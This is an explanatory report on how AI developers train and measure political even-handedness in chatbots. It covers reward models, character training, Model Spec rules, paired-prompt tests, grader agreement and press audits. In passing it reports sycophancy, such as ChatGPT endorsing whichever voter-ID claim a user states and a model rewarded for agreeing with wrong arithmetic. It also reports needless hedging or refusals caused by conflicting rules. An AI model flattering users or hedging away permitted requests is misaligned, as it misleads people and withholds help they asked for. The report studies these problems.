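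Ghazaryan and Dönmez also show how much a test's format can matter. A 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the morally acceptable option in 39 per cent of one set of pairs under the original wording, and in 99.6 per cent when the prompt included an instruction for the task. The statements Fulay and colleagues used were not answers to a user's question, so the lean they measured might be larger or smaller in an actual conversation.

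None of these experiments systematically compared balanced answers with one-sided ones, which is the larger gap in this evidence. A reward model could score the left-leaning statement above the right-leaning one and still score a balanced answer highest. Training with that reward model would make the chat model hedge, and the lean might show only when a user insisted on a position. To test this, researchers would need to score all three kinds of answer on topics where it is known how divided the public is.

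### Recording who disagrees

Knowing each rater's background would let a developer correct for an unrepresentative group. In the invented example, raters split 70–30, and the majority's answer averages 3.8. If the developer knows which side each rater is on and that the public splits 50–50, weighting the two sides equally lowers that average to 3, below the balanced answer's 3.5.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was designed to capture such differences. It contains people's feedback on more than 27,000 exchanges with language models, along with nine facts about each person, including age, education, religion and region. Community Alignment (2025) collects preferences in several languages. Ghate and colleagues point out that neither dataset isolates the reason for a choice. If a religious participant in PRISM rejects an answer about abortion, the reason could be the answer's position, length or tone.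 They therefore generated their own pairs, in which values and style vary independently, but this meant using invented users and answers.

A reward model could in principle use a description of a person to predict how that person will receive an answer. Elle tried this by adding a line of background to the survey questions, such as the respondent's sex or age, and found very small effects. Ghate and colleagues had more success with newer models and much longer profiles, made up of about 200 statements of a person's values and four of their preferences in style. Given the full profile, the best model chose the answer that suited the person about 75 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent when it received only the relevant statements. (The second figure is high partly by design, since the team kept only pairs that GPT-4.1 judged correctly with that information.)

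The models also gave style too much weight. When one answer matched a person's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. Someone who opposes abortion and likes short answers would presumably prefer a long answer that takes their view seriously to a short one that dismisses it, but these models would often predict the opposite.

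## What written instructions teach about controversy

When raters follow a written instruction to prefer balanced answers on controversial topics, part of the training signal comes from that instruction. To save human work, a developer can also give the instruction to a grader model and have it score the answers.

### From a sentence to a training signal

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called character training. Anthropic writes short descriptions of how Claude should behave, called traits, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match them more closely. It has used some of the published traits since early 2024. One of them is that Claude should discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible".

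Training on a written rule usually resembles RLHF, with a grader model in place of the reward model. The chat model writes several answers to a request such as "Should abortion be legal?" The grader reads the request, the rule and one answer at a time, and scores how well each answer fits the rule. The chat model is then trained using only those scores, so it doesn't need to see the rule.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chat model starts out giving one-sided answers to the abortion question 60 per cent of the time, balanced answers 30 per cent and refusals 10 per cent. The grader scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. If training runs until it can improve no further, the new probability of each kind of answer is proportional to

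old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Kind of answer | Before | Score | After, weak penalty (β = 0.2) | After, strong penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 60% | 0.2 | 5% | 45% |
| Balanced | 30% | 0.9 | 90% | 45% |
| Refusal | 10% | 0.5 | 4% | 10% |

With the same rule and the same scores, one-sided answers nearly disappear in one case and remain as common as balanced ones in the other. Readers can therefore learn from a published rule what the developer wanted, but not how far training moved the model towards it.

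The scores also depend on how the grader interprets the rule. If a user asks whether a town should add fluoride to its water, a grader that treats this as a settled matter of dental health will score a plain recommendation highest, while one that treats it as a policy dispute will favor a survey of positions. The chat model learns from these scores, so it will learn to miss the disputes that the grader misses. This is a real risk if graders overlook as many disputes as GPT-3.5 did among the Quora questions.

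More detailed instructions for the grader reduce this problem but don't remove it. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standards of objectivity and used them to develop and check a grader's instructions. Under those instructions, the grader penalises one-sided coverage only in areas where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and it still has to decide which areas those are.

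Some methods do show the model the written rules during training. Anthropic names two on its Alignment Science blog. In its own method, Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the text of the rules before it answers. The same documents also guide human raters, so a single sentence in them can affect a chat model's training in several ways.

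### Instructions in the system prompt

Anthropic also puts its political standards in the system prompt on Claude.ai, which doesn't change the model. Deleting them from the prompt would take effect in the next conversation, whereas undoing character training would require training the model again. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can substantially affect Claude's answers but is not foolproof.

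Companies that build products on Claude do not have to adopt these standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values. Someone who asks about abortion in another company's app may therefore be talking to a model that has had the character training but has different instructions about politics, or none.

The two methods also require judgement at different times. The November 2025 prompt told Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, so Claude had to decide during each conversation whether a question was political. In character training, the scorer makes that decision beforehand, and the chat model only has to reproduce the resulting pattern.

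A system prompt can introduce a slant as easily as remove one. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

### A list of topics and a test

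Two of Anthropic's traits are meant to identify controversial topics, one through examples and the other through a test. Under the first, Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives without taking a side on topics like abortion rights, gun control measures, political parties, immigration policies and social justice. Under the second, Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on issues that it believes are complex and where it believes "reasonable people can disagree".

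A model can apply most of the list by recognising words. But the phrase "such as" leaves the list open, so the model has to judge whether other topics are similar enough, and the trait does not specify how they must be similar. Capital punishment resembles the examples in nearly every way. Catalan independence divides people just as sharply but plays no part in American elections. Wikipedia's list of wrestling employees resembles the examples only in that people fight over it.

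The test requires the model to judge whether an issue is complex and whether people can reasonably disagree about it, which is not quite the same as judging whether they actually disagree. Many American adults, for example, do not accept that humans evolved. A model that does not consider this position reasonable will say plainly that humans evolved, and its answer will be controversial among the American public. That may be the right answer to give, and it does not necessarily mean that the model overlooked the dispute.

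| Question | Trait with a list | Trait with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | Named, so no opinion | No strong stance, if both sides count as reasonable |
| Does abortion law vary by state? | Named, but the answer needs no opinion | No partisan stance to avoid |
| Should Catalonia be independent? | Depends on similarity to the examples | No strong stance, if both sides count as reasonable |
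| Did humans evolve? | Depends on similarity to the examples | Depends on whether the doubters count as reasonable |

A third criterion, from Anthropic's stated ideals, is that Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Consensus is easier to measure than reasonableness, but the result may depend on whether researchers ask scientists or the public, as with human evolution.

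Other traits depend on predicting how readers will react to an answer. Nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers. Claude should also be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A model could follow the list by recognising abortion as a listed topic and expressing no opinion, yet still fail by describing both positions in one side's vocabulary. Anthropic's ideals also include using neutral terms where possible, which requires knowing which terms each side objects to.

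Under one trait, Claude should acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints in conversations about cultural or social change. A model needs hardly any judgement about controversy to do this, because the instruction prescribes part of the answer. The model could learn it as a habit of phrasing.

Anthropic describes character training as experimental and says it regularly revises the traits. It reports no results for individual traits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list or the test had more effect on Claude.

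### Persuasive writing

Anthropic's traits and its stated ideals conflict when a user asks for an argument. One trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", sow division, or serve as political advertising or propaganda, but one of the ideals is that Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints if asked. If a user asks for the strongest case for banning handguns, for example, a good answer will be persuasive, and anyone could copy it into a campaign leaflet.

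Conflicting rules can produce hedging that neither rule calls for. For example, a grader might give each of three possible answers a score out of ten under each rule and use the average as the reward.

| Answer | Rule against rhetoric | Rule on the best case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Weak essay full of caveats | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The weak essay gets the highest average even though it comes second under both rules. A chat model trained on these invented scores would look cautious about gun control because two instructions conflict, not because of any judgement about the topic.

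The rules can be read as consistent. "Unduly" might cover only deception and pressure, and the ideal applies only when a user asks, and only to most viewpoints. Anthropic may also have changed its priorities between early 2024, when it was using traits of this kind, and November 2025, when it published the ideals. Its current test of political bias includes requests for persuasive essays and counts a failure to help as a refusal.

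The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a similar pair of rules, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It forbade helping with the "targeted manipulation of political views" but also instructed the model to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The word "targeted" narrows the ban, so an essay for one curious user probably falls outside it.

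Conflicts between principles can make models behave unpredictably. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models' responses to 300,000 scenarios. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers also tested five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Where models disagreed a lot, all five frequently violated the Model Spec, at 5 to 13 times the usual rate. The researchers traced these cases to direct conflicts between its principles.

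These scenarios were a stress test, so the figures are weak evidence of how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Many were not about party politics. In Anthropic's example, a user wants advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes, where business effectiveness conflicts with social equity. One model could easily hedge its answer to a request like that while another answers plainly, without either having judged how many people disagree.

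### Objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's written rules on controversy have changed several times. In the 2024 draft, OpenAI rejected fixed rules for controversial topics and sketched default behaviour instead. By February 2025, it instructed the model to assume an objective point of view and stated that no topic was off limits except those covered by its safety rules.

The October 2025 version uses politics to explain why defaults are necessary. A model discussing politics has to reconcile staying neutral with helping the user explore ideas freely. OpenAI accepts that a model could in theory work out the balance from general principles, but considers it impractical to do so during a conversation and thinks it would make the model less predictable.

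That version ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules, which OpenAI calls root rules, override everything else, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Next come instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then from developers who build on the model, then from users. Guidelines rank last, and the context of a conversation can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

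Objectivity is harder to override. In March 2026 OpenAI described it as a default that only an explicit instruction can change, because the model's stance on facts should not "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who sounds conservative should therefore get the same account of immigration as one who sounds liberal, unless they explicitly ask for something else, such as a speech against immigration. Under this rule, the model does not have to guess what the user would like to hear, but it still has to know what an objective account of immigration would include.

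Users often build a disputed claim into a question, as in "Why did the government let crime get out of control?" Before answering, the model has to decide whether the claim is false, unsupported or merely contested. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, records that the revision changed some defaults, removed most of the detailed style guidance and clarified how the model should use its judgement in unfamiliar situations. The announcement does not mention objectivity by name.

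OpenAI has also explained why it expects to keep some detailed guidance even as models improve. Models no longer need instructions to show their working in calculations, because they learned to do it anyway. OpenAI argues that value judgements are different, because being more intelligent doesn't settle which trade-off a model should make when people disagree about ethics. This seems right about how a model should handle a disputed question, but it applies less to recognising one. Whether people disagree is partly a factual matter, which a more capable model should be better at judging.

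In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but acknowledged that changes to the rules could account for some of the difference. An overall score doesn't show whether the models improved on political questions in particular.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal sales

The American government requires a form of neutrality in the AI systems it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Developers with no federal customers can ignore the order, but the large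 developers all have to take it into account.

This standard contrasts truth with ideology, while Anthropic's ideals depend on whether there is a consensus. A developer could satisfy both with a plain answer about human evolution. Facts alone will not settle whether universities should consider race in admissions, and the developer has to guess whether a survey of the arguments that includes the case for diversity programmes would count as balanced or ideological. The standard also names one political programme, which creates the same difficulty as Anthropic's list. A model trained to comply might become wary of diversity programmes without becoming more accurate in general.

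The order cannot explain why Anthropic began this work, because the company's training for even-handedness dates from early 2024. Roytburg's article carries a correction on this point.

### Training on slanted answers

A model that understands a rule such as "be unbiased" might be able to follow it even when every answer in its training was biased. Harris, Corra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Their method attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model learns to associate a slant with the evaluator who wanted it. After training, they ask the model for answers that would suit an ideal evaluator, whom it has never encountered.

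The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training data. The data covered 60 political and social categories, with six pairs of opposed positions per category and nine types of request per pair, for a total of 3,240 prompt pairs. Each answer followed one of four editorial profiles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. Under a progressive profile, progressive requests got strong answers and conservative requests got weak ones. Under a conservative profile, the reverse was true.

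The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,150 of these pairs in three ways. In the first version, each request included the correct label for its answer. The second was a baseline with no labels. In the third, the team shuffled the labels to check whether extra text in the prompt would help by itself. The team trained each version five times with different random seeds.

They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of opposed requests from Anthropic's public test set, with an "UNBIASED" label that had not appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether a model treated the two sides consistently and rated how much each answer hedged. The last column of the table gives the average gap in hedging between the two answers in a pair, on a scale of 1 to 5.

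| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Gap in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 1.67 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 1.69 |
| Original model, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% | – |

Training on slanted answers without labels lowered the model's even-handedness by about 32 percentage points. Correct labels raised it by 15 points over that baseline, a little under half of the loss, so the original model was still much more even-handed than any of the trained ones. A developer who already has an even-handed model would do better not to train it on slanted answers. The method could help only where slanted feedback is unavoidable.

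Harris and colleagues found that the correctly labelled model was most even-handed under the new label, "UNBIASED", but this may not show that it responded to the word's meaning. It could have learned to be slanted when given one of the four slanted labels, and to fall back partly on its original behaviour when given anything else. A model trained with shuffled labels could not have learned this, because its labels predicted nothing. Since both explanations predict the result, testing an unfamiliar label unrelated to balance would help to separate them.

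The training data were also unusually convenient because they included evaluators clearly identified as progressive or conservative, so the model could learn how answers change with the evaluator. A developer whose raters all lean the same way would lack this contrast. The grader is another weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 may favour the style of answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closely related model, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as directional.

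The second experiment doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. The team trained Qwen2.5 7B to check a user's one-digit additions and rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong answers. A label showed how easily the evaluator was swayed, from 33 to 100 per cent in training. When the team set the label to 0 per cent, a level not used in training, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. But the method worked in only six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with the user.

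Every request in the political experiment was political, and the label specified the desired treatment. The model never had to work out which requests called for balance, so the experiment tested its ability to follow a description rather than to recognise controversy.

### Whether models learn the rule or the topics

The main reason to expect a written rule to generalise better than a set of examples is that it covers requests nobody foresaw. "Reasonable people can disagree" applies equally to abortion and to a dispute that starts next year. But if a chat model is trained only on scores from a grader that applies the rule, it still learns from examples, which are its own answers and their scores. The model could learn the rule from these, or it could learn which topics it is rewarded for hedging on.

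There is some theoretical reason to expect the model to learn the rule "hedge where people disagree". Harris and colleagues review evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. If a model already represents the fact that people disagree about a topic, this rule may be simpler than separate habits for abortion, guns and immigration. But "hedge when the request sounds political" is also simple, and it would get the same scores on most training requests.

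Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 requests, of which 950 either concern famous disputes or involve no dispute. A model that has learned the rule and a model that has learned political keywords will behave identically on those 950. They can differ only on the other 50, and even if the keyword model gets all of those wrong, it loses just 5 per cent of the available reward. OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Model Spec partly because of this kind of failure, in which a model gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then goes wrong in new situations.

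Well-chosen examples can discourage a model from judging an answer by its topic alone. OpenAI pairs many of its principles with a hard request and two answers, one acceptable and one not. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one begins with ethical questions. A model that had learned to moralise whenever tobacco came up would get this wrong. Equivalent examples for controversy would be undisputed facts about abortion and fierce disputes about wrestling. OpenAI deliberately gives few examples with its principles and relies on larger sets of tests to cover everything else.

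Claude's behaviour offers a small piece of evidence that models learn more than the listed topics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Claude refused about as often on Catalan independence as on abortion, though only abortion is on Anthropic's published list. But Anthropic's traits may not be the cause, because Catalan independence is a well-known dispute that sounds political, and Google's Gemma refused every time on both topics.

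The case for rules is stronger when the model can read the rule as it answers, as with a system prompt, because it can then apply the rule to topics that never came up in training. The case is weaker when the rule affected only the scores used in training. To find out how much weaker, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on the trait with the list and the other on the trait with the test, using the same requests and grader. They could then ask both copies about local and unfamiliar disputes. If both hedged on the same questions, the difference in wording would not have affected what they learned about when to hedge.

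## Whether a model can grade its own answers for even-handedness

Developers need thousands of scored answers to check whether an instruction to be even-handed has worked, and they now leave most of the scoring to language models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and each used one of the models under test as the grader.

A grader can see the answers for both sides at once, which gives it a clear advantage over a model answering a user. ChatGPT could not compare the two answers when it listed accomplishments for Biden and none for Trump.

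### When two requests are true counterparts

A paired-prompts test gives a model two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as writing a persuasive essay for voter ID laws and writing one against them. The model is even-handed if it answers both with the same depth, engagement and quality. The grader compares the two answers with each other, so nobody has to write the correct neutral answer.

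The comparison is fair only if the requests match in everything else. They should set the same task in the same tone, and their claims should be similarly strong and similarly supported by evidence. "Argue that taxes on the rich should rise" and "Argue that taxes on the rich should fall" are a close match. If the second request were "Argue that all taxation is theft", a weaker essay would be little evidence of the model's politics, because the claim is more extreme.

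Evidence is the hardest condition to meet. The prompts "Argue that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming" and "Argue that human activity is not the main cause of recent global warming" have almost identical wording, but a writer can cite decades of measurements for the first and very little for the second. An honest model would write one strong essay and one weak one, or would add a correction to the second. A grader that looks for equally strong evidence would mark the pair down, and a model could pass only by holding back evidence on one side or inventing it on the other. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that several studies have found models that focus on accuracy appearing biased because the facts favour one side.

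These two requests are therefore not true counterparts, and a pair for and against a carbon tax would be a better test. But it is hard to decide which topics to include. Most economists think tariffs do more harm than good, for example, but many voters disagree. The decision to include or exclude tariffs can be biased too.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing how models analyse pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. It also compares the results with those for control pairs, because a model's answers to two requests always differ somewhat, and without a control it is hard to tell how much of a gap is due to politics. All seven models had higher bias scores on the main pairs than on the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B).

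### Anthropic's test

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays and policy analysis to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own, on three measures:

- **Even-handedness**: whether the two answers in a pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.
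- **Opposing perspectives**: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
- **Refusals**: whether the model declines the request.

The table gives the results as percentages. Anthropic's text states no exact figure where there is a dash.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | – | – |
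| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Sonnet 4.5 ranked two competitors above itself, so it didn't favour its own answers in any crude way. The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to interpret because both Claude models had the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Those instructions could account for some of the five-point gap, although Gemini came first without any.

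A model can score high for even-handedness without giving balanced answers. Many of the requests ask for one side's case, so a model can get full marks on the main measure by arguing either side equally forcefully, even if it never acknowledges the other. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the other side in only 35 per cent of its answers (Anthropic first published 28 per cent and corrected it eleven days later).

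Later Claude models score about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3 per cent of pairs, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 per cent of requests, down from 5.1 per cent. Anthropic says the improvement came on requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

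On 1,350 pairs, that is a drop from about 69 failures to about 23. With so few failures left, the test can hardly distinguish between good models. A Claude model also still does the grading. The prompts have been public since November 2025, and the new model's knowledge runs to June 2026, so they could be in its training data. That would make a high score easier to get, but there is no evidence that it happened.

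### OpenAI's test

OpenAI did not compare answers in pairs. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each answer for bias from 0 to 1, taking five kinds of bias into account:

- **User invalidation**: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
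- **User escalation**: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression**: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage**: leaving out legitimate viewpoints when the user has not asked for one side.
- **Political refusals**: declining a political question without a valid reason.

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

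A 30 per cent lower score does not necessarily mean 30 per cent less bias, because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity did not score 0. Suppose, for illustration, that a reference answer typically scores 0.03 and a model improves from 0.10 to 0.07. Its score has fallen by 30 per cent, but its distance from the reference answers has fallen from 0.07 to 0.04, or 43 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is unattainable, which may be why the reference answers did not score 0.

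OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of political answers could show bias under the same estimate.

OpenAI reports that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled all the model families it tested away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The result depends on whether the prompts are equally provocative. One liberal prompt asks why conservatives "weaponize 'family values'" to strip women of basic rights. Its conservative counterpart asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. The liberal prompt accuses political opponents of bad faith, while the conservative one complains about what young women believe. A model that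 escalated more on the liberal prompt might be responding to the stronger accusation. The published examples are too few to show whether the rest of the set has the same problem.

### Whether the grader can be trusted

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models repeat some of the grading. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs and as Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

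Raw agreement flatters graders when nearly everything passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90 per cent of pairs, close to the average in Anthropic's table, but choose them at random. They will both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

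If chance agreement is 82 per cent, an observed agreement of 92 per cent gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. If the human graders passed only 70 per cent of their pairs, their chance agreement would be 58 per cent and their kappa about 0.64, higher than the models'. Anthropic doesn't give the pass rate in the human exercise, so we can't conclude from the human graders' 85 per cent agreement that they did worse than the models.

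Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that different graders gave to the tested models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With so few models, one outlier such as Llama 4 can produce a high correlation even if the graders rank the others differently.

Two graders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If both regard one side's vocabulary as the neutral way to describe abortion, both will pass a pair of answers written in that vocabulary. Models do share some political errors of this kind. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. A grader in a paired test may do much better,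 because comparing two answers is easier than placing an article on a scale.

In an appendix, Anthropic describes having GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5's grades differed most from Sonnet 4.5's on answers from Llama 4, the model that failed most often, so Anthropic's staff read those answers to find out why. They found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task, and pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued.

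Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of voter ID laws and gets one, while another asks for an essay against them and is told that the issue is complex and people have different perspectives. GPT-5 might pass this pair because neither answer attacks anyone's politics, even though the second user didn't get an essay. Training with a grader that passes such pairs would reward vague answers. Sonnet 4.5 failed pairs like this, which fits the definition of even-handedness better.

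Part of the difference may be technical. Sonnet 4.5's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts, while GPT-5 wrote its verdict because its probabilities are not available. Anthropic could not set the two graders to exactly the same threshold. Anthropic's own staff interpreted the disagreements, applying Anthropic's definition.

Some researchers use several graders. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models describe the positions of political parties, has at least three models judge each answer's impartiality. If three judges each make errors on 10 per cent of answers, independently, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If all three make the same errors, the majority will also be wrong on 10 per cent. The *Polistemics* judges also receive the source passages, with the relevant ones marked, so they can check an answer against a document instead of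 relying on their own sense of balance. This works for questions about what a party has promised, but judges have no such document for questions about whether the promise is a good idea.

### What American readers perceived

The most direct alternative is to ask people. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the answers were anonymous, so a reader who distrusts Elon Musk could not deliberately mark down his company's model.

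Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people perceived nearly every model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

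One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model called for abolition, partly because the penalty gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less slanted and higher in quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

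Westwood and his co-authors don't think readers mistook facts for bias, because most of the topics are about competing values and because Democrats saw the slant too. The second reason is stronger, since Democrats have no obvious motive to describe a plain fact as biased towards their own side. Still, readers' perceptions are a poor guide to bias where the facts are clear. Hall acknowledges that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one slanted.

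This study comes closer than either developer's test to measuring whether an answer is controversial, because it records how the relevant people reacted to it. It is also relevant to whether a grader model could replace those people. Hall told Harrison in May 2025 that an AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Models have improved a lot since then, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published checks compare a grader's judgments with those of Republicans and Democrats.

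### The Washington Post and Forum AI

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test of six models. Its journalists asked each model political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50 per cent for Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative.

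Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent. Grok 4.3 varied the most, giving only left-leaning arguments in 40 per cent of its answers, both sides in 27 per cent and only right-leaning arguments in 33 per cent, according to Business Today. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case one answer would move a model's score by more than three percentage points.

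The *Post*'s measure treats every question as having two sides worth presenting. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The measure counts this as balance, but most Republicans would not recognise conquest as their position.

In May, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, published a larger audit, *Introducing NewsBench*, which put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A bipartisan group of former officials, economists and journalists defined a good answer, and Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 per cent of the time. Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned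 right four times as often as left.

Those ratios show which way the failures leaned, not how common they were. A chatbot with 13 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure in 3,000 answers has a more lopsided ratio than a chatbot with 400 and 100, though it fails far less often.

In an example from Forum AI, one prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and another stated that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given.

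ChatGPT's behaviour here is a problem for the paired-prompts method. A grader that only checks whether the two sides got the same treatment would let ChatGPT agree with both users, as long as its two answers were equally long, detailed and well argued. That would be appropriate if the users had asked for persuasive essays, but they had only stated an opinion. OpenAI's test has a category for this, user escalation, which shows one advantage of scoring answers individually.

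### How one model can get opposite verdicts

Claude Opus 4.7 was even-handed on 95 per cent of Anthropic's pairs in April 2026. Two months later, the *Post* found that 43 per cent of answers from its close successor, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be right, because the *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, and such a short format can turn a slight preference into a one-sided answer. Suppose a model finds the left-leaning argument slightly more convincing on 24 of 30 questions. If it has room for one argument, it will give only the left-leaning one on those 24 questions, which is 80 per cent of its answers. If it has room for two, it might give both every time. It might also write equally good essays for either side when asked, and then the paired essays would not show the preference at all.

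*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation by rerunning the experiment and removing the *Post*'s restrictions one after another. The last step also dropped questions on which fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

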